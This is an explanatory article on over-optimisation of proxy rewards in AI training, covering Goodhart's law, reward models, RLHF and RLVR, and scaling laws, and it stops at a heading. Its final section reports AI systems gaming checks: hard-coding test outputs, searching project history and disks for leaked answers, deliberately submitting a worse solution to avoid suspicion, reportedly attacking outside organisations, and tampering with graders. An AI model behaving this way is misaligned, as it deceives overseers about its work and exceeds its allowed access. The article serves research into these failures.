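# Over-optimisation of proxy rewards, and the cost of human and automated evaluation

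## What is a proxy reward, and who or what does the evaluating?

In artificial intelligence, over-optimisation happens when developers train or select a system so hard on a measurable score that the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stops improving or gets worse. The *true objective* is what the people setting the task want. Usually nobody can measure it directly, so developers use a *proxy reward*, a number that an evaluator, such as a set of tests or a human rater, assigns to each output. Much of the difficulty comes from cost. Developers can run automated checks on every output, but these cover only part of the goal, and careful human review, which covers more of it, is too expensive to use everywhere.

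A bug in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, shows most of the problem. One of SymPy's functions solves equations of the form xⁿ = a (mod p). It finds numbers x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. Zero is a solution whenever p divides a, but the function failed to return it. The bug became a task in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 such problems in which a language model gets a bug report and the code from before the fix, and has to write the repair. The true objective is roughly what SymPy's maintainers would want, which is for the function to return every solution, the rest of the library to still work, and the code to be readable.

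### Four evaluators of one repair

Unit tests are small programs that call a function with chosen inputs and compare the result with the expected answer. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the two sets of tests that SWE-bench Verified uses. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The second set contains regression tests, which should pass both before and after the fix. The model is not shown either set. *SWE-Master* (2026), a method for training bug-fixing agents, uses the same scheme to give a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

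Tests check behaviour only on the inputs someone wrote down. Suppose the tests used only the example in the SymPy report, where a is 289 (17 squared), n is 5 and p is 17. A patch that returns zero for exactly those three numbers would pass, but the function would still be broken for other inputs. Developers accept this weakness because a bug has many correct repairs and it is hard to formally prove that any one of them is correct. According to *Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning* (2025), this is why the field adopted testing as a proxy.

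A *reward model* is a model trained to predict another evaluator's verdicts, most often those of human raters. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) is a reward model for bug repairs. It reads the full record of an agent's work, without running the code, and answers "yes" (resolved) or "no". The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". A reward model might well give a low score to the patch with the three hard-coded numbers, because they are visible in the code. But SWE-RM was trained on examples labelled by running tests, so it can miss the same faults that those tests miss.

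An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted to grade outputs, often against a list of criteria called a rubric. *SWE-World* (2026) describes the usual approach for bug repairs as asking the judge for only a yes or no. *SWE-World* instead trains a model to write a simulated test report before giving its verdict, which makes the verdict easier to inspect, though no test has run. An LLM judge is similar to a reward model. Both can read the same patch and answer the same question, and the main difference is whether the model was trained to grade.

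Agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) had several language models judge whether summaries were faithful to their source articles. Two of the strongest models agreed with each other 89% of the time, compared with 73% for human raters, yet both did worse than a 2023 model trained specifically for that task. The two models probably relied on similar features of the text.

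The last evaluator is an expert. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the AI-evaluation nonprofit METR had four maintainers of three other projects in the benchmark review patches much as they would review any contribution. They could reject a patch for failing to solve the problem, breaking other code, or being badly written. An expert would probably reject the 289 patch on sight. Experts are noisy too. METR mixed in the original human-written fixes, which the projects had accepted years before, without telling reviewers which patches were which. The reviewers accepted only about 68% of these original fixes.

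Any of these evaluators becomes a *verifier* once its verdict serves as the reward. A verifier produces a *false positive* when it accepts bad work, like the 289 patch, and a *false negative* when it rejects good work. The SymPy task produces false negatives because the original fix dealt with three bug reports and its tests cover all three, while the task text describes only one. OpenAI found that models often fixed the bug in the text and then failed the tests for the other two.

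That was one of many flawed tasks. When OpenAI's engineers audited 138 problems that its o3 model could not reliably solve, they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. The audit covered only problems the model struggled with, so this figure can't be applied to the whole benchmark. False positives, where the tests accept an incomplete repair, are harder to count, and two reviews of the successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, disagreed about how common they were. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, human engineers judged them to be the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, while a parallel review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, put the figure at 4.1%.

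### From a score to a change in behaviour

In reinforcement learning, the model under training is called the *policy*, and one attempt by the policy at one task is a *rollout*. The procedure, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in full, is a loop. The policy produces several rollouts for a prompt. The verifier scores each one. The training algorithm compares each score with an average, then adjusts the policy's internal weights so that better-than-average rollouts become more likely and worse-than-average ones less likely. In symbols, the change in the weights θ is

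Δθ ∝ A × ∇ log π(y | x)

where x is the prompt, y is the rollout and π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to y. The gradient term is the direction in weight space that makes y more likely. A, the *advantage*, is how far the rollout's score lies above or below the average.

Suppose one of four attempts at the SymPy bug passes the tests and scores 1, while the rest fail and score 0. A common variant calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the mean score of the other three attempts from its own score. The passing attempt gets 1 − 0 = 1, and each failing attempt gets 0 − 1/3 = −1/3. If all four had passed or all four failed, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the task.

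This calculation doesn't take into account whether the bug was fixed. If the one passing attempt was the 289 patch, its advantage is still 1, and the update makes hard-coded answers more likely. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) generalise this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. For a pass/fail verifier with no false negatives, the expected reward is the probability of a correct response plus the probability of a false positive. Training pushes up this sum, but the reward doesn't distinguish between the two terms.

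Developers can also optimise without changing the model's weights. In *best-of-n* sampling, they draw n outputs, score them all and keep the one with the highest score. Each answer therefore requires paying for n attempts. An early OpenAI post on the method reports that picking the best of 64 answers from WebGPT, a model that answers questions by browsing the web, beat the version trained by reinforcement learning. Shum and colleagues raised one model's success rate at repairing bugs in SWE-bench Verified from 51.6% to 62.0% by using SWE-RM to choose among 32 attempts.

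Best-of-n is still optimisation against a proxy, and with a bad scorer it can make results worse. When Shum and colleagues trained their reward model on fewer than 5,000 examples, choosing from a larger pool sometimes gave worse results. They explain that a larger pool is more likely to contain an unusual failed attempt that the scorer rates far too highly, and best-of-n then selects that attempt.

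### Reward and measurement

An evaluation can supply the reward that a system trains on, or it can measure the system afterwards without affecting its training. The same code can do either job, and Gehrmann argues that researchers on reward models and researchers on evaluation metrics have been building much the same thing while rarely citing each other. The evaluator's mistakes affect what the system learns only when its scores are used as the reward.

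Suppose a test suite wrongly accepts 2 in every 100 repairs from a model that never trained against it. That is tolerable for measurement, because the pass rate is only two percentage points too high and a comparison between two models probably still holds. If training then uses the suite as the reward, every wrongly accepted repair earns full reward, so the model learns to write more of them. The error rate can therefore rise above 2% even if the tests stay the same, because it depends on what the model writes.

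Shum and colleagues had two reward models that were almost equally good at best-of-n selection, improving success rates by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. When they used each model as the reward in reinforcement learning, training progressed smoothly with the first but became unstable and eventually collapsed with the second.

The reason seems to be that selection needs only the top-ranked attempt to be good, while reinforcement learning uses the score of every attempt, including the near-misses. The second model's AUC, a standard measure of how well scores separate good attempts from bad across the whole range (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.095 lower. It was also about three times worse calibrated, meaning that its scores were a poorer guide to the chance of success. A score of 0.9 misleads the policy if only 60% of the attempts that receive it are correct. This comparison of two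 small early models can't show which defect was responsible, but it does show that a score that works well for selection isn't necessarily safe to train on.

Some projects therefore keep the published figure separate from the training reward. The bug-fixing agent in *ExecCritic* (2026) trains with feedback from one selected test per task. It receives a reward of 0.1 for a valid patch that fails that test and 0.2 for one that passes it but fails the official suite. The reported success rate ignores this partial credit and counts only the official suite's result. Even a separate measurement can become less reliable with repeated use. For example, a team that keeps whichever of twenty training runs scores best on a benchmark is applying best-of-n selection to whole models.

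Economists met the same problem first. In a paper for a 1975 conference in Sydney, Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once the authorities start using it for control. The Reserve Bank of Australia lists this paper as the first reference to "Goodhart's Law". Central banks had been choosing whichever measure of the money supply best tracked inflation, and the chosen measures then broke down most badly. Goodhart later called his remark a "humorous, throwaway line" in *Goodhart's law* (2018). The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the popular version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

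### The two usual pipelines

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is used for goals that no program can check, such as giving helpful answers. People compare or rate a sample of outputs, and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. The reward model then scores the policy's rollouts in place of people, which can mean thousands or millions of batches. Developers usually limit how far the policy drifts from the starting model by subtracting a penalty from the reward, based on the *KL divergence* between the two models' outputs, a measure of how much they differ.

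This pipeline uses raters' judgements, made in a controlled setting, as a proxy for what users want, and a reward model's predictions as a proxy for those judgements. Lambert regards over-optimisation as unavoidable in RLHF because the reward comes from a learned model that is at best correlated with real usefulness.

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that compares the answer with a known solution or runs the code against tests. The result of that check is the reward. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces the idea to two 2024 projects, DeepSeekMath and Tülu 3. RLVR is attractive partly because it costs less. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, points out that it requires neither collecting human preferences nor training a reward model. It suits mathematics, code, formal logic, games and factual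 questions whose answers are in a database. The KL penalty is less common in RLVR, and many developers omit it.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the absence of reward-model error as RLVR's key advantage, and its "only failure mode" as solutions that pass verification without being correct. This is broadly true, but the failure mode is a large one, and the 289 patch is an example. A deterministic check gives the same verdict every time, but that verdict can still be wrong because it depends on tests that somebody chose.

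### Over-optimisation, reward hacking and ordinary error

Over-optimisation occurs when, past some point in training or selection, optimising the proxy further no longer improves the true objective. Lambert distinguishes it from *overfitting*, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised model does get better at earning the proxy reward, even on new examples, but the proxy is a flawed measure of the true objective.

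*Reward hacking* occurs when a policy scores well by doing something other than the intended task. The policy needs no intention to cheat, since the update rule reinforces whatever scored well. Hacking and over-optimisation often occur together, but either can occur without the other. One hard-coded patch among a thousand genuine repairs is a reward hack with no visible effect on average quality. A chatbot whose answers grow steadily longer and more confident, but no more helpful, may be over-optimised even though no single answer looks like a trick.

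An ordinary error is a failure to do the task correctly, such as a repair that attempts the general case but crashes on negative numbers. If a test covers negative numbers, the repair scores 0 and training discourages the error. If no test does, the repair is a false positive, and training reinforces it just as it would reinforce a shortcut that looks deliberate. Moya and colleagues therefore call every accepted wrong answer a "hack", whatever its cause, which is broader than the usual meaning. They also cite an older definition from Skalse and colleagues, under which a proxy is hackable if one policy can have a higher expected proxy reward than another but a lower expected true reward. Hackability in this sense is a property of the proxy, so it can exist before anyone has trained on that proxy.

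## Why can a score keep rising after real quality has started to fall?

Most flawed scores track quality at first. Answers that a reward model scores highly tend to be better, which is why people train on those scores. As optimisation goes on, the connection between score and quality weakens, and it sometimes reverses, so that each further gain in score comes with a loss of quality.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that go by the name of Goodhart's law. In the *regressional* variant, selecting for a high score also selects for errors that happen to raise the score. The applicant with the top mark in an entrance exam is probably very able, but probably also had a good day. In the *extremal* variant, optimisation goes beyond the range in which anyone observed the connection between score and quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward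 Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of answer length. If longer answers were better throughout a reward model's training data, the model learns that longer is always better and keeps rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

The *causal* variant arises when score and quality are correlated but raising the score does not improve quality. A teacher who alters grades raises the class average without anyone learning more. The hard-coded SymPy patch likewise improves a test result without improving the code. The *adversarial* variant requires another party with different goals. In the usual example, which may be a legend, British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it.

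These mechanisms often operate together, but they differ a great deal in how much harm they can do.

### Random error makes a score too optimistic

The regressional case is the easiest to work out. Suppose an evaluator's score for a model's output equals the output's quality plus a random error. Quality and error are independent, and both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If an output scores 3, its expected quality is 1.5, because quality and error have the same distribution and so each accounts for half the score on average.

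If the variances differ, the score divides in proportion to them:

expected quality = s × Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(N))

where s is the score above average, Q is quality and N is the error, or noise. The fraction is always positive, so a higher score always predicts higher quality. With equal variances, a score of 6 predicts 3 and a score of 10 predicts 5. The shortfall grows, and anyone who takes the score at face value will be more and more disappointed. But picking the highest-scoring output is still the right decision. Gao and colleagues, who prove this formula, note that it can't explain their own experiments, in which quality did eventually fall.

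The result depends on the bell shape, which makes very large errors extremely rare. Suppose instead that once in every thousand outputs the evaluator misreads something and adds 10 points. A score of 3 still predicts a quality of about 1.5. But without a misreading, a score of 10 would be a seven-standard-deviation event, far less likely than one in a thousand, so an output that scores 10 was almost certainly misread, and its expected quality is back at zero. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove a general version. If the error follows a power law, which makes extreme values fairly common, and has a thicker tail than the goal, then score and quality are negatively correlated among the top scores.

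Even then, as long as the error is independent of quality, choosing the top-scoring output can't be worse on average than choosing at random, because for any given error a better output is more likely to win. Optimisation can lose its gains this way, but the result can end up worse than the starting model only if errors tend to raise the scores of bad outputs more than those of good ones. Independence is therefore a large assumption, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a formalisation that doesn't require it.

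### What theorists have proved about imperfect proxies

Ideally, a proxy would be simpler than the true objective but never rank a worse outcome above a better one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call such a proxy *unhackable* in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. In their example, a cleaning robot's owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. Rewarding the robot only for cleaning the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because this reward never ranks a worse set of clean rooms above a better one. If the reward covers only the attic, it is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together.

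The robot either cleans a room or doesn't, so it has only eight possible policies. Language models instead choose actions with probabilities that training can adjust by tiny amounts. For policies like these, Skalse and colleagues prove that an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or be useless because it gives every policy the same value.

The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of its *visit counts* (how often it takes each action in each situation), with the rewards as weights. Two such sums that rank policies differently must increase in different directions. If policies can change slightly in any direction, some small change will therefore raise one sum and lower the other. Considering only policies that already score well on the proxy doesn't rule out such a change, because those policies can also vary continuously.

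The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. With a finite list of policies, like the robot's, useful unhackable proxies do exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) slightly corrects this result by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on a single line.

The theorem proves that a harmful change of policy exists, but training may never find it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", because it counts a proxy as hackable even if the only disagreement involves a policy that training would never reach, such as a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, also find the definition too restrictive. Still, the theorem rules out certifying a realistic proxy as safe under unlimited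 optimisation merely because it is close to the true reward.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study what happens when an optimiser keeps increasing a proxy that covers only some of the attributes of the world a person cares about. In their model, more of each attribute is always better, but resources are limited, so more of one eventually means less of another.

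Their example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The true objective is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose the platform starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement, and 7 each of diversity and well-being. The true total is 16 and the proxy is 2. Optimisation shifts resources towards revenue and engagement until all four attributes equal 5. The true total is then 20, the highest possible, and the proxy is 10. But the platform can still raise the proxy to about 14.1 by cutting diversity and well-being to zero. The true total then also falls to about 14.1, below its starting value of 16.

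The early gains are real because the platform starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, and giving up a little of either frees resources for a large gain in revenue. That trade gets steadily worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were above its minimum, the optimiser could reduce it, use the freed resources to increase a measured attribute, and score higher.

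They also show that the loss has no limit if an omitted attribute can get bad enough and gains in other attributes can't keep making up for its decline. (Formally, the feasible states above any given level of utility must form a compact set.) So an omission does limited damage if the omitted attribute can't get very bad. The theorem also assumes that nobody revises the proxy along the way.

Karwowski and colleagues, in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), explain the turning point geometrically. They assume finitely many situations and actions, so the achievable visit counts form a solid with flat faces, and a reward function is a direction in the same space. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, summarise the explanation as follows. The best policies for the proxy and true rewards diverge once optimisation reaches a face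 on which the two rewards conflict.

For example, suppose an agent has 10 hours to divide between fixing bugs, writing documentation and idling. An hour of fixing has a true value of 3 and an hour of documentation 2, but the proxy swaps these values. If the agent starts out completely idle, the fastest way to raise the proxy is to add 2 hours of fixing for every 3 of documentation. Both rewards rise until the idle time runs out, at 4 hours of fixing and 6 of documentation, when the true reward is 24 and the proxy is 26. After that, the proxy can rise only if documentation replaces fixing. When the agent spends all 10 hours on documentation, the proxy is 30 and the true reward has fallen to 20. This fall could not have been predicted from the earlier part of either curve.

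The two rewards in this example are only about 23 degrees apart, and much smaller angles can do more harm. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the proxy gives a small reward for being in an intermediate state on the way to the real goal. Reaching the goal earns a large reward, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state, so an agent that maximises average proxy reward stays in the intermediate state.

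*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the most pessimistic result. The paper proves that when a fixed proxy scores only outcomes, an optimiser that always finds the best policy for it tends to produce catastrophe, unless the designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. The proof assumes that nearly all possible outcomes are far worse than the present one. Under the same conditions, random behaviour is safe because reaching an extreme outcome takes competence, and an agent with the right limit on its capabilities produces valuable results. As with the recommender and the 10-hour agent, some optimisation helps but too much does harm.

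### The curve that Gao and colleagues measured

These theorems do little to show where the turning point lies for an actual language model. To plot it, researchers need to know the true quality of outputs at many stages of optimisation, and collecting that many human ratings is very expensive. In 2022 Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, avoided this cost by using a model in place of human raters. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and treated its score, the *gold score*, as the true quality. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, held back a tenth for validation, and used the rest to train smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

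They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one, and found that the curves were simplest in terms of its square root, d. For best-of-n sampling the gain in gold score was

R = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it was

R = d(α − β log d)

with separately fitted values of α and β for each method. Roughly, α describes how much the proxy helps at the start and β how quickly its flaws catch up. Gao and colleagues link the two to different variants of Goodhart's law. Even the early gains in gold score fall short of the gains in proxy score, as regressional error would predict. They attribute the later decline, which β describes, mainly to the extremal variant.

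For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of attempts. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen only to make the arithmetic easy, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2. This corresponds to a KL divergence of 4, or about 147 attempts.

| Attempts (n) | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
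| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

At 60,000 attempts the gold score is about a third below its peak, and the whole gain is lost at about 24 million. The curve is also very flat near the top. Sixteen attempts bring 90% of the benefit for about a ninth of the cost of the 147 needed to reach the peak, so with these numbers a developer concerned about cost would stop long before over-optimisation began.

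Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 before running the experiment up to n = 60,000. The formula predicted the new results well, which is better evidence for it than if they had fitted it to those results afterwards.

Quality changes more gradually with KL in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n, but reinforcement learning needs far more KL for the same gain. Best-of-n only picks from the starting model's own outputs, so KL grows slowly, with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each update builds on the last, and KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. A KL limit that suits one method is therefore a poor guide for the other.

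Average scores don't show how odd the individual winning answers can be. One test riddle asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 attempts, a 12-million-parameter proxy ranked "A sponge" highest (proxy score 0.23, gold score 0.48). Out of 100, it ranked a description of a tornado highest (proxy score 0.90, gold score −0.34). Out of 30,000, the winner was an answer about potholes, which got a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge, so the gold model's scores can be strange too.

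### Bigger reward models, more data and bigger policies

Larger reward models lowered β for both methods. In reinforcement learning, this delayed the decline and raised the peak, but the early gains were no steeper because α stayed nearly constant.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons improved the gold score substantially, whereas training four times on the same comparisons made no difference. It seems that developers can't avoid the cost of human ratings by reusing them.

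Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues have since proposed one, based on experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score achievable with each proxy. The peak gain grew roughly with the square root of log M. The fitted curves also include a constant, but if the gain were exactly proportional, 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only about 40%.

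Their theory explains this by treating optimisation as a search for the best of many responses, whose quality follows a bell curve and can be learned only through comparisons. M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses, and the best of 2M draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as M grows. The exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root explained 99.0% of the variation, compared with 99.2% for the proposed law and only 57% for straight-line growth.

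When Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the larger one began with better answers, gained less from optimisation and peaked at almost the same KL. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. This surprised them because they had expected a larger policy to exploit the proxy faster. However, they compared only two sizes, and later results look different.

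### Remedies that limit the optimisation

Developers can avoid this decline through *early stopping*, which means ending training, or drawing fewer attempts, before quality falls. Because the proxy score is still rising at that point, they need a more trustworthy evaluation to know when to stop. Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule that provably halts before the true reward falls, but it requires a limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, which developers rarely know.

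The usual alternative is a KL penalty, but Gao and colleagues found that it worked no better than early stopping. Training with the penalty settled at a smaller KL. At any given KL, the gold score was the same as without the penalty but the proxy score was higher, so the penalty widened the gap between them. They warn that this result might be sensitive to their training settings.

How much KL to allow depends on the reward model. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller budget wastes information in those comparisons, and a larger one risks optimising for the reward model's errors. Developers can use this result to adjust a working budget as they collect more data, but not to set the first one. The experiments covered only best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates reinforcement learning, with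 no policy training.

Limits can also be too tight. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories using preferences from LLM judges. The policy wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge chose one, and training made the chosen story more likely relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. One coefficient controls how closely the policy keeps to that copy. Relaxing it from the tightest setting to the loosest raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122 on an Elo scale, the kind used to rank chess players. At least over runs of that length, the tighter limit did more to hold back quality than to protect it.

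A deeper weakness is that KL measures how much the outputs have changed but not what changed. Gao and colleagues note that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL. Suppose the starting model produces a certain bizarre output once in a billion attempts, and the evaluator mistakenly scores it at 10,000. A policy that produces it 1% of the time raises the average score by about 100, with a KL of only 0.15. By comparison, choosing the better of two attempts gives a KL of 0.19. A KL penalty is therefore weak protection against an evaluator that occasionally makes very large mistakes.

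*Ensembles* reduce the errors themselves. Developers train several reward models and use their average score, or a more cautious figure such as the lowest. In the earlier example, an output with a score of 3 had an expected quality of 1.5. If four reward models with independent errors give that output an average score of 3, the error variance drops to a quarter and the expected quality rises to 2.4. But models trained on the same ratings tend to make the same mistakes. If half of the error variance is common to all four, the expected quality is only about 1.85, and adding more models cannot raise it above 2. Coste and colleagues (2024) found that ensembles help against over-optimisation, while Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that they reduce reward hacking without eliminating it, because the models share error patterns. Every model in the ensemble also has to score every output, which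 multiplies the cost of running the evaluator.

A more recent idea is *gradient regularisation*, which penalises the policy during training when a small change in its weights would sharply change the objective. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares it with KL penalties and with *reference resets*, in which developers periodically replace the starting model in the penalty with a newer version of the policy. In tests on models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, gradient regularisation worked well with reward models of varying accuracy, though resets did slightly better with the most accurate one, where there was less hacking to prevent. Gradient regularisation also helped with a programmatic reward for grade-school mathematics problems. Without regularisation, a small model concentrated on a bonus for correct formatting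 and got more answers wrong, and gradient regularisation prevented this. All of these models were small, so the results may not hold for the largest systems.

### Where the laws may fail

Gao and colleagues trained policies from the GPT-3 series. They didn't expect models that weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, so their curves leave out the adversarial variant. They warned that the laws might break down once models became capable of such manipulation. Current agents are very different from the systems in that experiment, and some can find and exploit weaknesses in their own tests.

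Smooth curves may also be falsely reassuring. Skalse and colleagues point to earlier experiments in simulated environments and games where the true reward rose with the proxy and then suddenly collapsed. A formula fitted to the smooth part of such a run would not have predicted the collapse. In one of these experiments, Pan and colleagues wrote flawed rewards by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

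The stories experiment complicates the finding about policy size. With judges that reasoned before giving a verdict, the two smallest policies reached their highest gold rating near the end of training, around step 460. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion one around step 130. Raychev and colleagues counted training steps, while Gao and colleagues measured KL, so the two results don't strictly conflict. But a training length that is safe for one policy may be much too long for a larger one. With judges that answered directly, larger policies did better throughout.

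Accuracy on a fixed test also doesn't reliably show which evaluator will remain useful when a policy is trained against it. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of human-written stories, yet the direct judges produced policies with a higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so this doesn't show that reasoning itself was the problem. Even among versions of one reasoning judge, the version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3%. Size was a better guide than accuracy, since larger judges generally produced better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. This fits what Gao and colleagues found for reward models.

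The largest gap in all these experiments is between the gold score and what people want. Gao and colleagues say that their set-up leaves out this second source of error, because the gold model is also a proxy for human judgement. In the stories experiment, the gold model was trained on Reddit votes. Raychev and colleagues found that when one of the successful runs reached its highest gold score, 94% of its stories began with the same line. The direct judges had won on gold score, but when a different LLM judge compared the best stories from the two kinds of training, it preferred those from the direct judges in only 42 of 80 pairs.

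## How do AI systems game automated checks?

AI systems have found many ways to pass automated checks without doing the task. Some exploit behaviour that the tests don't cover. Others find an answer that someone left accessible, or tamper with the program that calculates the score.

In the best-known early case, an AI steering a boat in the racing video game CoastRunners learned to drive in circles collecting bonus items instead of finishing the race. The game gave points for these items whether or not the boat finished. The AI broke none of the game's rules, and the game added up the points correctly. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists this case among the early exploits of simple metrics.

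In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR points out that the boat's AI could not have known it was cheating, because it did not know what the objects in the game were or what its designers wanted. Language models often do know when they are cheating. When METR asked OpenAI's o3 model whether one of its plans to cheat matched what the user wanted, it answered "no" all ten times.

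### Gaps in test coverage

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see and run tests of individual features. Hidden tests then used the same features in combination, without adding new requirements.

One task was to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into something a computer can run. OpenAI's Codex agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table, and submitted a "compiler" that printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program managing the agent kept whichever version had the highest visible score,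 so it discarded the real compiler.

Most of the gaps that Zhao and colleagues found were less blatant. On a database task, agents often wrote separate code for each type of query. In one example, every single-feature test passed but only 35% of the hidden tests did, because the pieces couldn't share information. The agent wasn't trying to cheat here. It had improved its code until the visible tests passed, and those tests never required the pieces to work together. (Code can also pass every test honestly and still be something a maintainer would reject, which is a separate problem.)

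### Leaked answers

To build a bug-fixing task like the SymPy one, researchers copy the project and restore it to its state just before the repair. If they do this carelessly, the repair stays in the project's stored history, where an agent can look it up. *Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on training agents with a mixture of tasks, describes agents looking up repairs this way both during training and on SWE-bench Verified. In another environment, an agent copied the missing code from a leftover build of the project.

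When an AI system retrieves a known solution to a bug, the repair it submits is correct, so writing more tests would not expose the problem. But the score no longer measures the ability to fix bugs, and training on it rewards looking up solutions. The coding-tool company Cursor had a model audit 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 Max. According to Rogero, the model classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved a known solution.

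Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested what models do when there is no answer to find. Gui took 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects, removed all later history, cut off the network and ran each model three times per task. Nearly every model still searched for an answer. The models typically started with an honest attempt and, when it stalled, searched the project's history, then the raw storage beneath it, and finally the whole disk. More models searched on the harder tasks. Gui thinks the models learned this habit in training environments that did leak answers. The experiment involved no training, so it can't confirm this, but the models' long searches for missing answers do look habitual.

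*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports a more calculated case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos (the safety document published with the model). The model gained unauthorised access to a task's correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

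Models have also searched for answers outside the test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the AI repository Hugging Face and several other organisations, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests. Rogero reports that before these attacks, the models had taken control of an internal OpenAI system, and that OpenAI had discovered this, patched the system and continued training.

### Tampering with the grader

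METR asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring program calculated the correct answer, compared it with the output of o3's code and measured how long that code took. o3's code found the answer that the scorer had already calculated and returned it instead of doing the calculation itself. It also disabled a safeguard in the timing, so it seemed to finish almost instantly. On another occasion, o3 changed what "equal" meant, so that any output would match the expected one.

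Agents can also edit the tests or change the settings that control which tests run. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen team at Alibaba lists these as separate behaviours to look for in an agent's record. Types of exploit can overlap. The graphics-chip program used a leaked answer and interfered with the grader at the same time.

### How often does it happen?

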